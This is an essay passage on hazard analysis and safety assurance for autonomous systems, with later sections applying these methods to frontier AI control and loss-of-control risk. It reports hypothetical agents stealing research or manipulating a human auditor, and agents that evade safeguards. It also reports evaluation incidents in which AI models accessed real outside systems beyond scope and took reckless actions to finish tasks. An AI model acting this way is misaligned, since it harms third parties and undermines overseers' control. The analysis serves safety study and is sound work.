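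Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, point out that the standard gives no guidance on setting a numerical limit for what remains. They also consider some unknown triggering conditions inevitable in a complex system, especially those that need an unusual combination of circumstances. They distinguish uncertainty that engineers can express as a probability from uncertainty that they can only describe as a scenario, and from complete ignorance of something relevant. A Bayesian network handles probabilities well. It can include a scenario if someone guesses a probability for it, but it cannot reveal a danger that nobody put into it. Burton and McDermid conclude that a machine must also be resilient, or able to cope with events its designers did not foresee.

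UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products whose third edition appeared in 2023, asks developers for a *safety case*. This is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Developers can choose their own methods, so a behavioural model can be part of the evidence if they explain why it is believable.

The University of York's guidance on the Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments (SACE) explains how to build such a case. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Assuring Autonomy International Programme launch new guidance* describes it as the first detailed process for doing this for autonomous systems. The Foundation's *World first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI* reports that York researchers have since included it in the BIG Argument, a broader framework for AI safety cases.

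A safety case suits a behavioural model better than a single numerical limit because it can combine assumptions, simulations, proofs and trials. Its weakness is that a persuasive argument may still be wrong. For the delivery robot, a developer could present a proof, 30,000 successful crossings and a careful STPA, all for streets without side turnings. The robot's actual route has a side turning, and an assessor would have to notice that the evidence does not cover it.

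Road regulators often use human drivers as the standard. In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a statement of safety principles that aims for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government called for evidence in June 2025 and consulted on the statement from 17 June to 9 September 2026 (Allchorne, Folan and McCabe, *Automated vehicles*, 2026). This standard is easier to understand than one in a billion, but it needs a measurable definition. For example, if careful drivers injured someone once per million miles, a company would need about three million miles without an injury to show with 95% confidence that its cars were no worse. Some requirements in California's 2026 rules are much quicker to check, such as answering calls from emergency services within 30 seconds.

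Shipping rules are changing in a similar way. Neurohr and colleagues reported in 2025 that the International Maritime Organization was on track to complete a voluntary code for autonomous ships in 2026, with performance goals instead of detailed instructions. DNV, which sets technical rules for ships and certifies them, introduced a classification for autonomous and remotely operated ships in 2024 and wants them to be at least as safe as conventional ones. DNV also took part in the Norwegian research on risk models with the university NTNU and the manufacturer Kongsberg Maritime, according to NTNU's *ORCAS* project page. Its staff should therefore understand such models well, but an assessor from outside the project would be more independent.

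Whichever of these routes is used, a model still needs testing after approval. Burton and McDermid want companies to monitor how far events differ from their predictions, and they ask which indicators should prompt a regulator to step in. During the San Francisco power cut, for example, a limit on how long Waymo's cars wait for an answer would have shown that the company's rule for dark traffic lights was failing while the backlog was still growing.

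Burton returned to the problem with Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (2025), a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium. The three start from the principle that autonomous systems that use AI should achieve a level of integrity comparable to that of conventional safety-critical systems. They trace the gaps in current safety arguments to underlying causes of uncertainty, and propose combining several extensions of conventional assurance in one framework. They expect this only to "go some way" towards closing the gaps.

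## Whether these models fit systems that learn

Hazard analysis methods compare a machine's behaviour with something people have written down. An FMEA uses the specification of a part, a HAZOP uses the designers' intention, STPA uses a safety constraint, and model checking uses a formal property. A machine that learns may have no written design to deviate from, and it may change after the assessment.

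So far, the delivery robot's planner has followed the rule that it may start only in a gap of at least five seconds. Suppose its engineers replace the planner with a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from adjusting a very large set of numbers until its outputs match examples, in this case recordings of 100,000 successful crossings. The network contains no explicit five-second rule. If the robot starts in a gap of 4.6 seconds, an analyst can't say whether the network has failed, because there is no specification for it to violate. The engineers may also retrain the network next month or let it keep learning in the street.

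This weakens some methods more than others. The first hazard in the STPA example, that the robot is in a lane without enough time to clear it, is defined without reference to the planner, so it applies to the network unchanged. A gap of 4.6 seconds is still enough for a four-second crossing. An analyst who starts from hazards can therefore still recognise a dangerous command, but can no longer read the code to find out why the planner might give it.

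### The case for a new foundation

Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019) argue in *Autonomics* that adding to existing methods will not be enough for the next generation of autonomous systems. Sifakis had already explained why engineers cannot list everything that may happen around a driverless car. The three add that even with such a list, engineers often could not say what the machine should do.

One example is a robot that parks cars. Its buyers may ask whether it would notice a child left in the back seat or a pet asleep under the car, and what it would do if someone ran after it shouting. Engineers can add a sensor or a rule for each case they think of, but buyers and regulators also need a reason to trust the robot in cases nobody anticipated.

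Even a simple goal is hard to specify. Someone who replaces a cleaner with a robot could describe the actions (where to sweep), the objects (which kinds of dirt to remove) or the result (how the floor should look). They would still have to explain when the robot may unplug a lamp in the way. Conflicting goals are harder to specify. Courts argue at length over whether one person's decision in one situation was reasonable, and the engineers of an autonomous machine would have to settle many such questions in advance.

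Harel and colleagues also describe a delivery vehicle that repeats its route so precisely that it wears away the grass. A person watching would notice, but there are so many simulated runs that engineers need programs to watch most of them. Harel and colleagues think automatic detection looks impossible "unless we have an adequate specification of unexpected behavior".

They argue that neural networks are not the root of the problem, because many of these difficulties would remain even if researchers solved every open problem in machine learning or engineers went back to writing all the code by hand. This is their best answer to anyone who expects better tools for inspecting networks to solve the problem.

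The foundation they propose would include shared vocabularies for describing the world a machine works in, languages for stating and weighing goals, tools that detect behaviour nobody specified, and guidance on combining hand-written and learned parts. It would also include simulators that report what the machine perceived. Suppose a vehicle drives between two posts that are barely far enough apart. It may have judged the gap correctly or mistaken a post for something else, and an engineer who sees only the path cannot tell which.

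Harel and colleagues' diagnosis is more convincing than their remedy. A shared vocabulary would help to specify the cleaning robot, but someone would still have to think of worn grass before adding it, so the objection about unexpected behaviour also applies to the new foundation. They concede that insurance, the courts or limits on autonomy might allow companies to deploy such machines without a breakthrough, and Waymo's robotaxi fleet suggests they were right. The San Francisco power cut supports their diagnosis, since dark traffic lights, congestion and a queue of help requests were each foreseeable, but the trouble came from the combination.

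### Analysing decisions instead of components

The strongest case for extending existing methods comes from the University of York. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) argue that established principles, such as searching for single points of failure, still hold. But machines now make decisions that people used to make, often using learned components, so they say engineers should add analyses for those parts and keep using the existing methods.

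They describe a machine as sensing, understanding, deciding and acting in a cycle, which they note resembles Sifakis's own model. They add one analysis to look for ways errors could enter the machine's picture of the world, and another to look for decisions that would be bad even if that picture were perfect. They also set requirements for the performance and training data of learned components, which restores a declared intent in another form. For the delivery robot, engineers might require the network to detect 99.9% of cars within 70 metres in daylight, without saying how to recognise a car. A further stage covers what the machine does outside the conditions its developers planned for. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) updated the whole-system part of this approach, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, in July 2026.

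Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid (2022), in *Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems*, worked out the analysis of decisions in detail:

1. List the features of the surroundings that matter for a task.
2. Find each point at which the machine must decide something, and list its options. A vehicle can change only its speed and direction, so the list is short.
3. Combine each option with the real state of the world and with the state the machine believes.
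4. Judge the outcome of each combination.
5. For the hazardous ones, apply HAZOP to the steps that could lead to them, and write safety requirements.

For the delivery robot at the kerb, the gap in traffic is either long enough to cross or too short, which the robot classifies correctly or incorrectly, and the robot can then go or wait.

| Real gap | Robot's belief | If it goes | If it waits |
|---|---|---|---|
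| Long enough | Long enough | Correct | Safe but slow |
| Long enough | Too short | Safe by luck | Safe but slow |
| Too short | Long enough | Hazardous, because its belief is wrong | Safe by luck |
| Too short | Too short | Hazardous, because its decision is wrong | Correct |

It is hazardous for the robot to go in two of the eight cases, and each needs a different remedy. Better cameras would help if the robot misjudges the gap, but not if it judges the gap correctly and goes anyway. The method can work with a learned component because the analyst doesn't need to know how the robot forms its beliefs.

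Osborne and colleagues tried it on small robots that carry packages around a three-storey university building. At a blind corner, a robot can continue, slow down, take another route or stop. Continuing is hazardous if the robot has not noticed the corner, but stopping suddenly for a corner that isn't there may also be unsafe. The analysis produced 32 safety requirements, three of them for the building's control system. They then applied a full HAZOP to every step of the task. It ran to 834 lines and added no requirements for the robots.

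That is a large saving of effort, but weak evidence that the shorter method misses nothing. The same researchers did both analyses on one robot in a building they could largely control, and they used the same diagrams of the task for both, so anything missing from the diagrams was missing from both analyses. The requirement that the robot shall not falsely detect blind corners also shows how hard it is to write rules for a learned part, because no trained detector can guarantee this. The requirement would need to set a maximum rate of false detections instead.

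The method also works only if an analyst can list the machine's beliefs and options. A network that turns camera images directly into wheel speeds has no separate belief to compare with reality, and a software agent that can write any command has too many options to list.

### Machines that change their own settings

Systems that change after they are assessed pose a separate problem, which Diemert and Weber (2023) address by extending STPA in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*. A self-adaptive system consists of a *managed system*, which does the work, and a *managing system*, which monitors the managed system and changes its settings. According to Diemert and Weber, most earlier hazard analyses of such systems examined only the managed system and assumed that the managing system would work properly.

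Diemert and Weber therefore add the managing system to the control structure as four more controllers, which monitor, analyse, plan and carry out changes. They treat the store of knowledge about the managed system, its surroundings and its goals as a process model that the four controllers share. Probes bring information up to the managing system, and effectors take changes down. Higher-level controllers, such as people who revise the goals, can sit above the managing system.

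The analysts then classify each kind of adaptation, and the type determines which causes they must at least consider.

| Type | Meaning | Example for the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The change does not affect safety functions | It changes the language of its greeting |
| I | The system picks from settings that are safe in all conditions | It picks a minimum gap of eight or nine seconds |
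| II | The system picks from settings that are safe only in certain conditions | It uses five seconds on dry roads and eight on wet ones |
| III | Engineers cannot show in advance that the settings are safe, so the system must check them while operating | It learns its own minimum gap |

Suppose a Type III robot shortens its minimum gap by 0.1 seconds after every 1,000 crossings without an incident. After 10,000 crossings, the minimum has fallen from five seconds to four, exactly the time the robot needs to cross. Drivers may have been braking for the robot all along, in which case it has wrongly learned that short gaps are safe. Diemert and Weber's list of causes includes such incorrect knowledge, so an analyst using it has reason to ask how the robot could learn something false.

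They applied the method to three systems from the research literature.

| System | Type | Hazards | Unsafe control actions | Loss scenarios | Mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water heater | II | 1 | 8 | 12 | 15 |
| Wireless sensor network | III | 2 | 29 | 33 | 48 |
| Unmanned underwater vehicle | III | 3 | 45 | 60 | 50 |

In one scenario, a sensor on the underwater vehicle slows down. The managing system registers the slowdown, but its stored model of how accuracy depends on speed is wrong, so it chooses a speed at which the sensors give bad data. Every controller works correctly, and the fault is in the shared knowledge.

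These results show that analysts can apply the method, but not that it finds more than ordinary STPA would, because Diemert and Weber did not compare the two. The method also assumes a managing system divided into the four roles, with knowledge that engineers can inspect. A neural network that keeps training itself stores what it has learned in its weights, so engineers cannot simply look up the false lesson about short gaps.

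### An AI company as the system

Analysts have recently applied these methods to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) analyses a hypothetical company that uses an AI agent for its own research without knowing whether it can trust the agent. Mylius modelled the whole company, not just the AI model. The controllers in this system include the developers who give the agent tasks, the agent, the software and people that check its work, and the team that can shut it down.

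Mylius listed six losses and 18 hazards, focused on the theft of confidential research, and traced four unsafe control actions to their causes. In one, the team detects an attempted theft but delays the shutdown because the company wants an important project finished. In another, the agent persuades a human auditor to approve work the auditor would otherwise reject. The causes were organisational and human as well as technical, and included untested assumptions, such as the belief that nobody could manipulate the auditor.

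Mylius found factors that an earlier published safety argument for the same scenario had not made explicit. However, that argument was only a sketch. Mylius ran no other method for comparison and does not claim that only STPA could have found these factors. On the effort required, Mylius cites a Google pilot study of service reliability in which two engineers found defects while working part-time for five months. If Google had known of those defects earlier, it would probably have had at least four fewer major incidents.

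In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied three methods to a similar case, a generic AI company whose own engineers use a coding agent. They reconstructed the company from public documents. They define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, inspect, undo or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

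Alongside STPA and FRAM, they used *STECA*, a variant of STPA for early designs. In STECA, analysts read a description of how a system is meant to work and look for missing controllers, feedback and responsibilities. The description they used came from published safety frameworks and laws.

| Method | What the model contained | What it exposed | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| STECA | The controls that public documents describe | Duties with no named owner, and a power to widen the agent's use without a matching power to narrow it | Whether someone inside the company has the duty or power |
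| STPA | Safety staff, software engineers, the agent and the company's code | Correct commands that come too late because a decision or a warning was slow | Whether such delays happen in practice |
| FRAM | Four everyday activities and two background conditions | Safeguards that weaken together under the same pressures, or no longer suit a newly installed model | Harm from an agent that deliberately evades the safeguards |

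The FRAM analysis also revealed a slow loop in which people gradually come to judge the agent's new code by the standard of its earlier code. But analysts using FRAM normally assume that technology varies little and that variation comes from people doing their best. Carlucci and colleagues had to drop the first assumption for an AI agent, and they warn that a scheming agent would violate the second. They also discarded two patterns that turned out to be unrealistic or ordinary quality problems. They acknowledge that other analysts might have drawn the system differently and that language models suggested some of the candidate scenarios.

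Both studies set HAZOP and FMEA aside without trying them. Mylius argues that dividing a complex system into components misses what arises between them. Carlucci and colleagues say that FMEA lists the failures of single components, and that HAZOP assumes well-defined steps with a clear intention, not an adversary. They also reject numerical risk models, because there is no agreed way to break loss of control into steps and no catastrophic case from which to estimate probabilities.

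The argument against FMEA is sound, but the one against HAZOP is only partly convincing. It holds for the agent, which can do things nobody listed, but not for the people around it, whose duties have a clear intention. A HAZOP team that applied the guide word LATE to "stop the agent" would find the same late command that Carlucci and colleagues present as an example of STPA's strengths.

### A test that reached the real world

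The 2026 incidents at the AI company Anthropic are a test case for these hazard models. The company was testing how well its Claude models could break into computer systems. It told the Claude models that their environment was simulated and had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the internet. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems.

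Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) treated the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which "believed" what they had been told. Anthropic revised this view in its September alignment assessment, which also added the fourth incident. The assessment found that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had taken reckless actions to finish their task. It found no attempt to hide anything and no goal beyond the assigned exercise.

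The following table, written with hindsight, illustrates what each kind of model would have needed to contain for an analyst to foresee the hazard.

| Approach | What the model would have needed |
|---|---|
| FMEA or fault tree | The isolation of the test environment, as something that can be absent, with effects outside the test |
| HAZOP | Internet access as a parameter whose intended value is none, combined with MORE |
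| Competing behaviours | A restraint on harming others that gives way to finishing the task when the surroundings seem simulated |
| System dynamics | A growing stock of test records that nobody has reviewed, and the delay before anyone discovers an incident |
| STPA | Staff who believe the environment is sealed, an AI that treats its targets as simulated, and feedback that could correct both |
| FRAM | The dependence of the AI's instructions on how another organisation had set up the environment |
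| Formal verification | A state in which the environment is connected although the instructions deny it |
| Analysis of decisions | Real and simulated targets, each combined with both possible beliefs |

A model checker would have reported the test as safe if its model assumed a sealed environment. STPA and the analysis of decisions probably had the best chance of identifying the hazard, because both include a step for examining what happens when a controller's belief is false. But someone would still have had to doubt that the environment was isolated, and neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew about the connection.

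A false belief also does not explain every case. The model Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but continued because it assumed that the company was part of the exercise. An analyst who considered only the mistaken belief that the situation was simulated would have missed this case. For the delivery robot, the nearest equivalent is the last row of the decision table, in which the robot knows that the gap is too short and goes anyway.

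### Finding out what a model believes

To use STPA on a learned controller, an analyst needs to know its process model, meaning the beliefs it acts on. Engineers can read a hand-written planner's process model in its code, but they have to infer a learned controller's. Anthropic's investigation shows how well the available techniques for inferring it work on a current AI model.

The simplest technique is to read the reasoning a model writes as it works. Anthropic did this in July and later said it had made overly strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. Questioning the model was not much more reliable. The researchers paused the record of the most serious incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, and asked the model whether it might be causing real harm. It acknowledged that it might be in 13% of answers, but in 27% when they described the question as a private note.

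*Interpretability* tools examine a network's internal activity instead. One of Anthropic's tools translates that activity into sentences, and another measures how closely it resembles the activity that usually comes before a given word. Their results were weak evidence that Mythos 5 was sometimes less sure than it claimed. The first tool's sentences can contain fabrications and the second gives only single words, so Anthropic trusts them most when they agree. In 2026, interpretability could provide evidence for or against a guess about a model's beliefs, but it could not supply a process model for an analysis.

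In behavioural experiments, the researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said in about 1% of its steps that it was dealing with real systems. It could recognise a real system, but the context of the task biased how it interpreted the evidence.

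The researchers also edited the record and reran the model from the edited point. When they strengthened the signs of a real system at one step, the share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test stayed at about 45%. An explicit statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet did stop it from continuing by the original route. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped it 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

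An analyst can use these results, but they don't fit the usual process model, in which a belief leads to a command. A large change in the stated belief hardly changed the action, while the time since the last reminder had a large effect on it. The analyst would therefore have to include the recent history of the task in the context of an unsafe control action and describe the response as a probability.

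Testing before release had not warned Anthropic of misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tried an exercise that both mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within the permitted scope, but it has since built one. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. The newer models did this only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the result is uncertain evidence of how they would treat a real target.

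The episode partly supports both sides of the dispute. Engineers investigated, added a test and measured an improvement, much as people who want to extend existing methods recommend. But they could not test for the situation until they had thought of it and, as Harel and colleagues' argument implies, seeing everything inside the network would not have helped them think of it.

The delivery robot's engineers could run similar experiments on its learned planner by editing the position of an approaching car in recorded scenes. If the planner never chose "go" in 300 trials with a three-second gap, they could be 95% confident that it chooses "go" less than 1% of the time in such scenes. The earlier STPA table has 12 contexts in which the robot stands at the near kerb with too little time to cross. Testing all 12 this way would take 3,600 trials, which a simulator could run quickly. The engineers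 would have to repeat the trials after each retraining.
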